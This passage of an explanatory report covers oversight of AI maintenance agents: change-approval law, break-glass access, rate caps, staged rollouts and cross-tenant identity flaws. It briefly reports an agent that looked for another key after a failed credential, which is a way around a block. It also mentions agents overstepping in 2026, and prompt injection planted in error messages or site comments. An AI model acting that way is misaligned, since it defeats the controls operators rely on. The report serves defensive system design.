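In practice, approvals might rarely last. Recomputing an agent's authority took under four microseconds in a local benchmark, but collecting another 186 clean runs could take years. The company could shorten the wait by testing M2 on recorded cases from earlier removals and letting M2 work on a few sites in the meantime. It might also be tempted to declare that the old runs apply to "M1 and later versions", which would stop approvals from lapsing after updates. People who need the agent back at work should therefore not decide what the evidence covers.

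### What financial and payment rules require

Banks and payment companies aren't free to choose their own approval process. In the EU, the main law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which shares the abbreviation DORA with the survey programme but has no connection with it. The detailed rules under the Act, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes, cover all changes to software, hardware and security settings. Article 17 requires financial firms to:

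- keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and carry them out
- document each change's purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome
- plan how to abort a change or recover from a failed one
- assess and approve emergency changes after making them

Article 17 may require more separation of duties than the survey programme advises, though it doesn't mention a board. The programme recommends having a colleague on the same team review the code, but that colleague may belong to the same function as the people who requested the change and will carry it out. *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (Aquilina, 2026), an article from Malta's financial regulator, likewise urges firms to separate approvers from implementers for major changes, and to assess the risks of new technologies such as AI.

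Smaller firms face lighter requirements, but they must still record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes, according to Springlex's unofficial copy of the rules, *Article 38 ICT project and change management* (2024).

The rules on access may be harder to reconcile with an agent that holds more permissions than any employee. Article 21 requires firms to prevent combinations of access rights that someone could use to get around controls. An agent that can approve, issue and record a payment has such a combination. A firm could argue that separate approval outside the agent restores the control, but it would need to show that the agent can't bypass that approval. Article 21 also requires firms to review access rights to the most important systems at least every six months, and an agent's model might change more than once in that time.

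Companies that handle card payments follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the card industry enforces through contracts. Under one requirement, reproduced by the software seller Cloudaware in *Changes to all system components in the production environment*, each change needs a reason, a record of its effect on security, documented approval "by authorized parties", tests and a procedure for failures. A related requirement, also reproduced there, separates roles between test and live systems so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. Neither the phrase "authorized parties" nor the word "functions" in Article 17 makes clear whether an AI reviewer could qualify.

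Both sets of rules already contain a modest version of Shajari's idea. After a significant change, a company that handles payment cards must confirm that every applicable security requirement is still in place on the systems it changed. The Act (also on EUR-Lex) requires firms to retest their recovery plans after substantive changes to systems that support critical functions. A new model in an agent that maintains such systems could reasonably count as a substantive change. But the firm has to know about the update first, and the FCA found that most firms couldn't see all the changes their suppliers made.

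A customer that is a bank, if there is one among the 900, will probably ask the hosting company for evidence that someone approved the work on its site. With a fixed playbook, the company can produce the version it approved and a log of the run. If the agent chose its own steps, the company can show what the agent did, but the approval will cover only the instruction to remove the app.

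## Break-glass access in emergencies

Approval from a colleague, a board or a second AI takes time, and it may depend on software that has itself failed. If the service that checks permissions breaks, the engineers who could repair it may be unable to log in. Companies therefore keep a way around their own rules, called break-glass access after the fire alarms that people set off by breaking a pane of glass.

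Break-glass access can give one engineer, for an hour, every permission that the company normally withholds from all its staff. It is therefore an exception to the principle that nobody should be able to change all 900 sites alone, and the company has to decide whether an AI agent may use it too.

### How it differs from other urgent access

Break-glass access lets someone temporarily bypass the normal permission checks, and colleagues later review what she did. Just-in-time access is also temporary, but another person has to approve it first, so an engineer who can't reach an approver needs break-glass access instead.

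The term "emergency change" describes the change itself, not the access used to make it. An engineer who restarts one of her own 50 sites during an outage may be making an emergency change with her everyday permissions. Another engineer might use break-glass access only to read a log.

Companies don't always separate break-glass access from just-in-time access. Google requires a second person's approval even for emergency access to its most critical services, except when it has locked itself out. For sufficiently sensitive services, the requester must also cite an ongoing production emergency. This is closer to just-in-time access, and it works only if a second person is always on duty.

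### One emergency from start to finish

Suppose a faulty update makes the hosting company's permission service refuse every request. The same night, a shared database fails and takes 200 of the 900 sites offline. A well-run break-glass procedure might go like this:

1. Monitoring software detects both faults and opens an incident, which meets the conditions the company has set for emergency access.
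2. The engineer on call requests the access and gives the incident number as her reason.
3. The system lets her in for one hour.
4. It immediately alerts the security team and a second engineer.
5. It copies each of her commands to a log that she can't edit.
6. Her team goes through the log at its next weekly meeting.
7. The team works out why she needed the access, and builds a command that returns the permission service to its previous version. Next time, nobody has to break the glass for that fault.

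Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting break-glass access to the team responsible for keeping the service running. They also recommend that teams test it regularly. Otherwise, a company could discover during an outage that its emergency route has stopped working too.

An incident number is more useful than a typed explanation because a program can check it. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details and cites a case number, software can confirm that the case belongs to that customer. Teammates know what the job involves, so they are good at judging what software can't check, such as whether a colleague who keeps breaking the glass needs what she is opening. A central security team is better able to spot an intruder who moves from one team's systems to another's.

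Recording is often the weakest part of emergency access. Engineers usually get a session in which they can type any command, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that record such sessions. Even a complete transcript can be hard to follow. Narrower emergency access reduces these problems and limits the damage. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes a design for medical records that would open the smallest set relevant to the patient's apparent emergency. The hosting company could similarly open the 200 failed sites and leave the other 700 closed.

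### What hospitals learned

Hospitals have long dealt with this problem. In the United States, the security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires them to have a procedure for obtaining electronic health records in an emergency. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a 2009 doctoral thesis, explains that clinicians need a way past strict rules because care is often unpredictable and because getting the information matters more than privacy in a crisis.

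*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on break-glass exceptions. It found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Nobody could realistically check the logs for misuse, because they were huge and many of the reasons staff gave for access were uninformative or came from a preset list.

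*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a mapping review, cites a study in Norway in which about 12,300 staff, or 45% of users, had authorised themselves to open records. They had opened roughly half of 100,000 patients' records this way. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of those 50,000 records would take one person more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of work.

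Emergency overrides can be used unnecessarily even when they are rare. Australia's national system, My Health Record, lets patients restrict who sees their records, and lets clinics and pharmacies override the restriction if there is a serious threat to someone's health or safety. According to the Australian National Audit Office, monthly use of the override rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, which was only about 0.1% of all access to the system. But just 8.2% of uses involved a record that the patient had restricted, so in the other cases there was no restriction to override.

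Some staff clearly used it as intended. Patients had put access codes on only about 0.1% of records, so random use would almost never have reached a restricted one. The uses that overrode no restriction also did less harm to privacy than one might assume from the raw count. More worryingly, the agency that runs the system asked for a written explanation of every use, but some organisations never replied, and some of the replies indicated a possible breach of the law. The agency had reported none of these cases to the privacy regulator. Review had therefore failed at about 200 uses a month, far fewer than in the Norwegian study.

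The regulator later surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies that had used the override in 2022. OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* found that 65% of those that responded believed they hadn't used it that year. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Of the 89 with a policy of recording each use, almost half kept no such records. More than 63% gave no reason that met the legal test for an emergency, although this seems to include many that thought they had never used the override. A common reason was that the patient had consented, which doesn't meet that test but may make access lawful. Only 14 gave reasons that were all unlawful.

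When staff use break-glass access every day, an alarm no longer signals that anything is wrong, and real misuse is hard to find among the ordinary cases. Managers also have less reason to fix the normal rules, since everyone can get around them. Rostad and Edsberg did find the informative reasons in the log useful, because they showed what access the staff needed in their normal work.

These findings show that a promise to review every use of emergency access later achieves little unless someone has the time to do the review and the power to act on what they find. The findings concern people reading medical records and don't measure how many patients benefited, so they don't justify abolishing emergency access in hospitals, let alone in data centres.

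### Allowing first and undoing later

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, sets out a theory of when a system should let people exceed their permissions. In Povey's example, someone with a deadline arrives early at work and finds that a changed setting has stopped the printer. Nobody authorized to correct the setting is there. Normally this person should not edit it, but today a refusal means missing the deadline. Povey argues that companies consider the risk of granting access but rarely the risk of refusing it.

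Povey calls actions legitimate if the rules allow them, dangerous if the rules forbid them, and questionable if they may be reasonable but need permissions the user doesn't normally have. Most systems refuse anything the rules don't expressly allow. An "optimistic" system still blocks dangerous actions, but it allows questionable ones, records them, and lets an administrator reverse any that turn out to be wrong.

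Break-glass access depends on three assumptions: that users generally behave well, that they rarely need to take questionable actions, and that an administrator can repair any damage. The hospital logs contradict the assumption that such actions are rarely needed.

Povey turns the third into a technical requirement. The system may run a questionable operation only if someone has certified a second operation that returns the data to a valid state. Before the engineer changes a setting on site 612, for example, the system must save the old value and have a tested way to restore it. It must also record everything needed to reverse the change in a log that users can add to but can't alter. Povey built a prototype for the Unix operating system that could undo changes to files.

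Povey suggests that optimistic access might suit health care better than accounting, because in health care time is short and many people work together, while in accounting the risk of fraud is too high. However, an undo operation can only restore data, and it can't make a clerk forget a neighbour's psychiatric history. Limiting break-glass access to reading therefore does not necessarily make it safe.

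Refusing access can still do harm, for example when an engineer is locked out during an outage. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) compares too little access to a denial of service, an attack that stops people from using a system.

### Whether an agent may break the glass

The usual argument for giving people this access has three premises:

1. In some emergencies, delay costs more than misuse would.
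2. Nobody can write rules in advance for every emergency.
3. Staff know that colleagues will review what they did, so few of them abuse the access.

A company should therefore let trusted staff override its rules and answer for their actions later. The first two premises apply to agents at least as well as to people, since an agent is available at 3 a.m. and can start work within seconds. Microsoft's network agents still have no direct access to devices, and the third premise is the main reason for such caution.

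Povey expects an administrator who finds misuse to explain the mistake to the user, punish the user or take the privilege away. Taking the privilege away works on agents, and a company can revoke it for every copy at once. Explaining the mistake may help if engineers use the explanation to improve the agent's instructions. But punishment means nothing to an agent, which has no career to lose, so the prospect of a later review gives it little reason for restraint when it uses emergency access.

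One reply is that a named owner can answer for the agent. The deterrent then applies to the owner, who has good reason to restrict the agent beforehand, test it and refuse it access it can't handle, because she will take the blame. But she can't influence a decision it makes while she is asleep.

Agents may also mistake ordinary obstacles for emergencies. PocketOS's agent looked for another key when a credential failed during routine work. An agent that is often denied access could come to treat break-glass access as one more way to finish its work, much as hospital staff did. An attacker could also cause a small outage and leave instructions for the agent in an error message.

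The remedy is to let something other than the agent declare the emergency. The hosting company could limit emergency access to outages that independent monitoring detects or a person confirms. For this to work, the agent must be unable to change the monitoring data or open an incident itself. An agent could still bypass this control with a stray key, as PocketOS's agent did.

Even in a real emergency, an agent could finish doing damage before anyone responds to the alarm. If the second engineer answers within five minutes, which is fast for the middle of the night, an agent that changes one site a second could already have changed 300. Besides a time limit, the agent needs a limit on the number of actions, and a pause after the first action so that a separate program can check the result.

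Restricting the agent to reversible steps is more promising, because it doesn't depend on the agent's motives or judgement. Povey argued in 1999 that a system can let uncertified software change files if it can detect and reverse everything the software does. The same could apply to an agent that moves traffic to a standby server or restores an earlier setting.

But someone other than the agent has to decide which steps are reversible, and the agent must not be able to delete the backups or logs needed to reverse them. Some steps also become harder to reverse over time. If the agent switches a shop to last night's copy of its database, an engineer can easily switch back after one minute. After three hours, the copy will contain new orders that the original lacks, and someone will have to merge the two. Some repairs, such as destroying a stolen encryption key, can't be reversed at all.

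An engineer can authorize an emergency repair after the agent has prepared it. The agent investigates with read-only access, then shows her the exact commands, the evidence for them and their expected effects. Her approval covers only that repair. As with other approvals, she needs no access to the sites. If diagnosis is the slow part, this also avoids much of the delay.

The approval has to work when the permission service is down, so the company needs a separate route for it. A half-awake engineer may also agree to a plausible repair without checking it. If emergencies stay rare, she should at least be less prone to approval fatigue than someone who answers requests all day.

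### A night-time outage in numbers

Whether to wait for a person depends on what the outage costs, how likely each repair is to be wrong, and how much harm a wrong one would do. All the figures in this example are invented. The failed database has taken 200 sites offline, at a cost of $500 a minute. The company has three options:

- The agent repairs the fault at once, with a 5% chance of getting it wrong.
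- The engineer on call takes 5 minutes to read and approve the agent's prepared repair. She catches some of its mistakes, so the chance of a wrong repair falls to 3%.
- She takes 20 minutes to wake up, log in and investigate for herself, which lowers the chance to 2%.

Let c be the cost of the outage per minute, t the wait in minutes, p the chance of a wrong repair, and L the loss if the repair is wrong. The expected cost of each option is

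c × t + p × L

The time the repair itself takes is the same in each case, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Suppose the repair is to switch the sites to a standby database. If this is wrong, the sites stay offline for two more hours and L is $60,000. Suppose instead that the repair is to rebuild the damaged database. If this is wrong, it permanently erases customers' recent orders and L is $2 million.

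| Option | Cost of the wait | Expected total for the switch | Expected total for the rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts at once | $0 | $3,000 | $100,000 |
| Engineer approves the prepared repair | $2,500 | $4,300 | $62,500 |
| Engineer investigates first | $10,000 | $11,200 | $50,000 |

The agent should make the switch immediately, and the rebuild should wait for a full investigation. If the only choice is between acting at once and waiting 20 minutes, waiting is cheaper when a mistake would cost more than about $333,000, the loss L at which 0.05L equals 10,000 + 0.02L. With all three options, letting the agent act alone is cheapest if a mistake would cost less than $125,000. Between $125,000 and $750,000, the engineer should approve the prepared repair. Above $750,000, she should investigate first.

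If nobody could respond for more than two hours, having the agent do even the rebuild immediately would have a lower expected cost than waiting. But a small company might not survive a $2 million loss, so it would be right to wait longer than expected cost alone would justify. It could also put a second engineer on call, which would probably cost much less than either mistake.

The agent's 5% error rate is the least reliable number, because break-glass access exists for faults that nobody planned for, and the company will have few comparable repairs from which to estimate that rate. Acting at once is better than waiting 20 minutes for the switch unless the agent is wrong more than about 19% of the time, but it is justified for the rebuild only if the error rate is below 2.5%.

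False alarms can make waiting the better choice even when a mistake is cheap. Suppose only one in ten of the agent's emergencies is a real outage, but its repairs go wrong as often in false alarms as in real outages. Acting at once instead of waiting 20 minutes then saves an average of $1,000, down from $10,000. The additional risk of a wrong switch still costs 3% of $60,000, or $1,800, so the agent should wait for the engineer even though it could make the repair safely in most real emergencies.

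Whoever estimates these numbers effectively decides who gets to act. An agent trying to finish a repair shouldn't estimate the harm its own mistake would do. The company's engineers can estimate that for each repair during working hours and list the repairs the agent may make alone. Any repair not on the list would have to wait for a person to answer the phone, however long that takes.

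## Jobs that touch many customers at once

An agent can change hundreds of sites before an engineer answers an alarm, even during routine maintenance. It may have permission for each change, and each may look reasonable alone, but if they all repeat one mistake, together they can ruin the company. In the best-documented example, which didn't involve AI, Atlassian ran an ordinary, reviewed script in April 2022 that deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes.

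### Why scale is a risk of its own

Suppose each of the 18 engineers removes the retired app from her own 50 sites, with an independent 1% chance of an error that ruins all 50. An agent that does the whole job has a 1% chance of an error that ruins all 900. The expected loss is the same either way:

18 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.01 × 900 = 9 sites

The chance that at least one of the 18 engineers causes damage is about 17%, compared with 1% for the agent. But an accident by the agent destroys all 900 sites, and all 18 engineers would have to fail on the same night to do that. If the company can restore 50 sites by morning but needs weeks to restore 900, one accident by the agent does far more harm than 18 small ones on separate nights.

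Google calls automation a force multiplier. With a shared program, a bug stays fixed once someone fixes it, but errors are no longer independent. Google's engineers once set up a large storage cluster so that it didn't use the first disk in each machine. A year later, some automation treated machines with an unused first disk as empty and wiped the whole cluster, though Google had live copies of the data elsewhere.

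A list of permissions may not show how many customers a single job can affect, so companies need separate limits on that number. The Atlassian case is a good test of such limits.

### How Atlassian deleted 883 sites

Atlassian had bought an app called Insight and built its functions into another product, so it wanted to delete the old app from customers' sites. The review that Atlassian (2022) published afterwards describes how this went wrong:

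1. The team that wanted the app removed sent a list of identifiers to the team that would run the script. The list should have identified the copies of the app, but it identified the sites where customers had installed them.
2. Colleagues reviewed the script. They checked which operation it called and how, but not what the identifiers referred to.
3. Engineers tested the script in staging. The identifiers didn't exist there, so the test couldn't expose the error.
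4. The first live run covered 30 sites and worked perfectly. Its identifiers dated from before the misunderstanding and were correct.
5. On 5 April at 07:38 UTC, the script started on the main list. The deletion system accepted identifiers of either kind and deleted whatever each one named, with no warning. By 08:01 it had deleted 883 sites, which cut off 775 customers.

Atlassian had carried out a peer review, a test and a trial run. All three succeeded because none checked the list the final run would use.

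Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script deleted the sites through the normal process. The script had deleted about 300 sites by the time the first customer complained at 07:46. Atlassian confirmed the incident at 08:17, after the script had finished, and linked it to the script at 08:53. Most of the affected customers couldn't use the normal support form because it required the address of a working site. The script had also deleted contact details that Atlassian needed to reach them.

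This is a useful baseline for judging agents. An agent might have looked up a few identifiers and noticed that they named whole sites, which the script could not do. Or it might have trusted the list, as the reviewers did. Either way, the limits that would have contained the script would also contain an agent.

### Checking what the list refers to

The easiest fix is to build separate operations for deleting apps and deleting sites, so that the wrong kind of identifier produces an error. The software can also look up each identifier and show the reviewer a name. Few people would notice that a string of digits stands for a site, but the words "entire site" repeated 883 times would be hard to miss.

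Blank inputs can be as dangerous as wrong ones. Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for its customers, lets some of them use their own blocks of internet addresses. In February 2026 it introduced a task to clean up blocks that were awaiting deletion. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the task left the value of the filter for those blocks empty. The server treated this as a request for every block, and the task began to delete them all. In 50 minutes it withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those customers had brought, and made some customers' services unreachable. The task was part of a safety programme to replace risky manual work with automation.

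Software should reject an unclear request rather than default to the broadest action. A company can also require whoever starts a job to state how many items it should affect, and stop the job if the number doesn't match. This check would probably have caught Cloudflare's error, and the query that sent all of Google's content delivery machines to have their disks erased. It probably wouldn't have helped Atlassian, whose list had the right number of entries but the wrong kind.

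A correct list can also go out of date. Perot and Schulman describe a Google script that sent retired network switches for decommissioning. Nobody edited the script, but the data behind it changed, and it started to match every load balancer that handled traffic entering Google's data centres. A check on what an identifier refers to therefore has to run just before each action, as well as when someone approves the list.

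### Trial runs and staged rollouts

A trial run tests a job on a few customers first. If a fault affects a fraction f of sites, and the company picks n sites at random, the chance that at least one of them has the fault is

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Sites in the trial | Fault affects 2% of sites | Fault affects 0.5% of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 30 | 45% | 14% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% |
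| 150 | 95% | 53% |

A clean trial on ten customers' sites is weak evidence that a job is safe. If a fault affects 2% of sites, the trial has more than an 80% chance of missing it, and running the job on 900 sites would damage about 18 of them.

The error in Atlassian's list affected every entry, so a trial on one entry would have exposed it. The 30-site run did not expose it because it used different data. A trial has to draw its sites from the same list as the full run and use the same version of the program.

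The formula also assumes that sites are chosen at random. Atlassian promised to try future deletions on its own sites first and then move customers through in stages. This spares customers the worst mistakes, but a company's own sites may lack the unusual setups that cause problems on customers' sites.

Staged rollout repeats the trial at increasing sizes. Suppose the hosting company removes the app from 10 sites, then 90, then the remaining 800, and stops if it finds damage at the end of any stage. With a fault that affects 2% of sites, the expected number of damaged sites is

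10 × 0.02 + 0.98^10 × 90 × 0.02 + 0.98^100 × 800 × 0.02 ≈ 3.8

Without stages it would be 18. Most of the remaining risk comes from the 13% chance that the fault affects none of the first 100 sites and the company goes ahead with the other 800. Adding stages would reduce that risk.

If an agent chooses its own steps, the 2% may come from the agent rather than from the sites. The probabilities stay the same, but the remedy changes. Engineers can find and exclude other sites with an unusual setup that caused a fault, but they can't exclude the sites where an agent will choose a bad method, because nobody knows in advance which those are.

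Stages also help only if any damage is visible before the next stage begins. Cloudflare's task worked through the blocks gradually, which is why three-quarters of them survived, but it didn't pause to check the results. An engineer had to find the task and shut it down.

### Rate caps and automatic stops

The damage from a runaway job depends on its speed and on how long it runs:

items damaged = items per minute × minutes until it stops

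Atlassian's script deleted about 38 sites a minute and stopped only when it reached the end of its list. If Atlassian had capped deletions at 10 an hour, evenly spaced, the script would have deleted one site every six minutes. It would have deleted at most 7 sites by 08:17, when Atlassian confirmed the incident 39 minutes after the start, and at most 13 by 08:53, when engineers identified the script. Without the even spacing, the script could have used its whole hourly allowance in the first minute and deleted 10 sites by 08:17.

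This calculation overstates the cap's benefit, because it assumes that Atlassian would have responded just as fast. The first complaint arrived after about 300 sites had been deleted. At the slower pace, only two would have been deleted by then, and many of the sites on the list were inactive or had few users. Hours might have passed before anyone complained, with ten more sites deleted each hour. A slow job therefore needs a program that checks for damage, so that the company doesn't depend on customers to report it.

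Atlassian could have had such a program load each site after the script processed it, and halt the script if the site didn't appear. The script's speed matters even with an automatic stop. If the program took two minutes to notice the first missing site, the script would have deleted more than 75 sites by then at its actual speed, and one at the capped speed.

Google puts limits like these in a central service called SRSly, which it has used since 2009. Before acting, a program tells the service what it wants to do and to which machine, and the service answers yes or no with a reason. Perot and Schulman give examples of its rules:

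- Each hour, a data centre may send at most 1% of its load balancers for decommissioning.
- At most 5% of a data centre's content delivery machines may be rebooting at once.
- No program may disrupt web search if the search team's on-call engineer has recently had an alert.
- If recent upgrades to a type of switch have broken switches, further upgrades must stop.

The paper describing the service says that it has prevented many outages, but gives no figures. A central service has the advantage of counting every caller's requests together, so eighteen copies of an agent would share one allowance instead of having one each.

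Health checks miss some damage. The load balancers that Google's script decommissioned kept working because they received no signal that they had been retired. A program that tested whether traffic was flowing would have found nothing wrong, but a 1% cap would still have limited the script. Tuber and Trumic say Cloudflare intends to stop changes that are too fast or too broad, as well as those that harm customers' services. Cloudflare has since reported completing a large engineering effort to make configuration changes safer.

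Caps also delay urgent work. At 10 an hour, removing an app from 900 sites takes 90 hours. That is fine if the app is obsolete, but not if attackers are already exploiting a flaw in it. Google lets engineers override SRSly for urgent work, such as installing a security patch faster, and each override expires automatically. An agent shouldn't be able to grant itself an override. The systems it changes should also enforce the cap themselves, because a blocked agent may try another route, as PocketOS's agent did.

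### Delayed deletion

Atlassian's main remedy, like Railway's after the PocketOS accident, was to delay deletions so that customers could reverse them. Atlassian first reduced the number of services that could delete sites, then announced that it would suspend each site for 14 days before deleting it. During that time, the customer's administrators would see a notice and could ask for the site back.

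A delay would have made recovery much easier, because nobody would have had to rebuild the sites from backups. It would not have prevented the outage, since customers can't use a suspended site either.

Even a suspension can take a long time to undo. In May 2026 an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended many accounts, including that of Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Railway regained access to its account within about 20 minutes of its first alarm. But its disks, machines and network each had to be recovered separately, and the outage lasted about eight hours. It also affected customers whose programs ran elsewhere, because Railway's traffic routing depended on a service in Google Cloud. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google had not publicly explained the suspension.

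A delay is also useless if nobody knows a deletion is coming. In the UniSuper case, the blank field had given the pension fund's private cloud, machines reserved for one customer, a hidden one-year term. Google Cloud says it warns customers before deletions they request, but nobody had requested this one, so UniSuper got no warning. The disruption at the fund, which has more than 600,000 members, lasted from 2 to 15 May 2024, according to TechSpot.

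Google sent a warning only when it deleted data for one particular reason. If it had sent one before every deletion, UniSuper would have had time to object. A trial or a rate cap would not have helped, because the mistake affected one customer and had no visible effect for a year. Google later checked all its other private clouds of this type for the same hidden term.

Delayed deletion is popular, but it only protects against mistaken deletions. It doesn't help when a job overwrites 900 customers' records with wrong values or sends each of them the wrong invoice. To be able to reverse an overwrite, the company has to save the old values before the job changes them.

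### Restoring many customers at once

Atlassian had backups of everything it deleted and had practised restoring single sites, but it had never built a way to restore hundreds together. Each of its databases held many customers' records, so engineers couldn't return a whole database to its earlier state without undoing the work of unaffected customers. They had to extract each affected customer's data separately.

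The first restoration method took about 70 steps. It created a new site with new identifiers for each lost one, so engineers had to update the identifiers throughout the customer's data. Each batch took around 48 hours, and Atlassian estimated that restoring everyone this way would take three weeks. Its engineers then developed a second method that reused the old identifiers, which eliminated more than half of the steps and cut the time per batch to about 12 hours. They restored 112 sites with the first method and 771 with the second. Recovery took more than 800 times as long as the deletion, and the last customers got their sites back on 18 April.

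Most customers lost no more than the last five minutes of their work, and Atlassian later recovered more data for 57 customers whose first restoration had used older copies. Atlassian met its target for limiting data loss but missed its target for restoring service quickly. A company that tests only whether its backups are readable won't learn how long restoring service would take. Atlassian later committed to quarterly recovery exercises, with the first major one at the scale of the April deletion.

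A company could choose the size of a stage by how quickly it can repair an error. In the first nine days, Atlassian restored about 12 sites a day. A company with that capacity should hesitate to change 100 sites before checking the results, since an error could take more than a week to repair. The 7 sites lost under the hourly cap would have taken less than a day to restore.

Backups also have to survive a job that goes wrong. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, PocketOS's founder complained that Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so one request deleted both. TechSpot reported that UniSuper had lost its backups at Google too, but Google says copies in a separate storage service survived and, along with third-party backup software, helped with the recovery.

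### One identity across many tenants

Besides the risk that the company's own program will repeat a mistake, such a job creates a second risk, because the account that runs it has to work inside every tenant. Software normally keeps tenants apart by checking that each caller belongs to the tenant whose data it requests. A maintenance account has to be exempt from this check, and anyone who can imitate or steer that account gets the same exemption.

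The most serious known case is a flaw in Entra ID, the Microsoft service that manages logins for companies around the world. The security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema discovered it in July 2025, and *One Token to rule them all* (2025) explains how it worked. Some Microsoft services use "actor tokens" to act for a user when they contact another service. The actor token has Microsoft's signature, but the part that names the user does not, so whoever holds the token can fill in any name. An old Microsoft directory service also failed to check that the token and the user came from the same tenant. An attacker could therefore proceed as follows:

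1. Obtain an actor token in a tenant of the attacker's own.
2. Look up the victim company's tenant number, which is public.
3. Find the internal number of any user there. Microsoft issued these numbers in sequence, so guessing one would take minutes to hours.
4. Pose as that user and list the company's top administrators.
5. Pose as an administrator and change anything in the tenant.

One token worked for 24 hours against almost every tenant in the world, and nobody could cancel it sooner. It also bypassed the login rules that companies set for themselves, so even careful customers had no defence. Microsoft did not log the tokens it issued, and reading a victim's directory left no trace that the victim could find. Guest accounts made the flaw worse, because each guest's record contained their user number at their own company. An attacker could have used these numbers to move from company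 to company, with two requests for each.

Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after Mollema reported it and found no sign of abuse in its internal data. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft told customers they didn't need to do anything. Customers could do little to check for themselves except search for the unusual log entries that changes, but not reads, would have left.

A second Microsoft case involved Defender for Cloud, which scans customers' cloud accounts, including those at Amazon, for security problems. Evans's *Cloud Vendor Integrations Gone Wrong* describes a flaw that Evans and a colleague, Eric Johnson, reported in February 2024. Customers let Microsoft's scanner into their Amazon accounts, but under certain conditions, another party could get the scanner to reveal what it had found there, without a forged identity. The scanner was a confused deputy with access to many companies'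 accounts. Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

The standard defence is to give each customer a unique value. The scanner must present Alice's value to enter her account, so a request that Eve started fails because it carries Eve's value. Evans warns that this doesn't help if an attacker takes over Alice's login at the scanning company, or the scanning company itself.

Automation accounts are particularly attractive targets because they usually have the broad permissions that maintenance requires. Flaws in Azure Automation, a Microsoft service that runs customers' maintenance jobs, could have let any Azure user obtain the identity of another tenant's automation account. *Microsoft Researcher Reveals How Three Chained Azure Flaws Enabled Cross-Tenant Identity Takeover* (Witts, 2026) reports that part of the attack was capitalizing one letter in a request. Microsoft has since fixed the flaws,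 and no known attacks used them.

None of these cases needed an agent. Hartman argues in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that agents add to the problem, because one agent often has credentials for several services and prompt injection can steer it even when the code that checks permissions has no flaws.

### Splitting the job by tenant

The hosting company could eliminate the identity that works on every site by splitting the removal job into 900 runs, each with a credential that opens only one site. If a hostile comment on site 612 misleads the agent, the agent can harm only that site. Each run should also start with an empty context, so that text from one customer's site can't influence what the agent does on the next.

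Something still has to issue the 900 credentials, and a thief who controls it can get all of them. Hartman proposes a broker with two parts. One decides whether to grant a request but has no credentials. The other creates credentials that last seconds or minutes, but only when it receives a signed approval from the first. An attacker would have to take over both. Hartman's design is an early draft, so there is no record yet of how well it withstands attacks.

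Splitting the job by tenant stops an error in one tenant from affecting another, but the same error can still occur in every tenant. Atlassian's script could still have deleted all 883 sites using per-tenant credentials that allowed deletion, because each identifier belonged to a site on the list. Each credential has to limit the operation as well as the tenant, and the company still needs to cap the pace of the whole job.

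Some repairs can't be split by site. If 200 sites share a database and it fails, an agent with access to only one site can't repair it. The agent needs access to the whole database, which also lets it harm all 200 customers. The company can reduce the number of customers at risk in advance by using more, smaller databases. Four databases with 50 sites each would cost more to run, but a mistake on one would affect only 50 customers.

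Issuing a credential takes only a moment, but if each site also waits for its own check or approval, an urgent patch may reach the last customer days after the first.

### Asking each customer

Large cloud companies let customers decide whether the provider's staff may see their data. Microsoft's version for its Azure cloud is called Customer Lockbox, and works in four steps:

1. A Microsoft engineer who can't solve a problem with the standard tools requests temporary access.
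2. Microsoft's own system assesses the request, and may require a manager's approval.
3. If the engineer needs to see customer data, the customer's designated approver gets an email and can read the support ticket that explains why.
4. If the approver agrees, the engineer has access for a stated period. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires.

Google has a similar scheme. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, Google signs each request cryptographically so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and customers can revoke an active approval.

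These schemes suit a support engineer who needs to look at one company's data. The customer knows whether it asked for help, and if it refuses access, it mostly harms itself.

Waiting for a customer's approval can delay urgent repairs, so Microsoft doesn't ask for it in emergencies that fall outside its normal procedures, such as a major outage or a security incident. Google may approve a request automatically, without the customer, to deal with a time-sensitive outage, and records that it did so. Microsoft also doesn't seek approval for legal demands for data, or when an engineer comes across customer data by accident during other work. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analysis, describes Lockbox as useful for sensitive data but lists emergencies and legal demands among its limits.

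The exceptions are reasonable, but they cover some of the jobs that give an agent the most access. Both schemes also concern staff who want to see customers' data, so a program that deletes a site without reading it might never trigger a request.

Shared components are harder still, since one refusal affects everyone. Suppose a repair to the shared database needs the consent of all 200 customers who use it, and each has an independent 99% chance of agreeing in time. The chance that all of them do is

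0.99^200 ≈ 13%

For a component that all 900 customers share, the chance that every customer agrees is about 0.01%. The company could accept a majority vote, but that would overrule the customers who said no, when the reason for asking was to let each customer refuse.

Some customers may prefer a longer outage to access they haven't approved. Google turns off automatic approval for customers on certain plans that have stricter controls over where data is stored and who can access it. The hosting company could offer its bank customers the same choice if it also moved them to their own databases.

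## What cloud providers and AI companies let agents do

A hosting company deciding how far to trust an agent can look at what larger companies allow. Cloud providers sell agents that diagnose and repair customers' live systems, but normally require a person to approve each change. AI companies use agents inside their own networks and watch for signs that one has overstepped. Several agents overstepped in 2026, mostly during tests.

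### Agents that repair live systems

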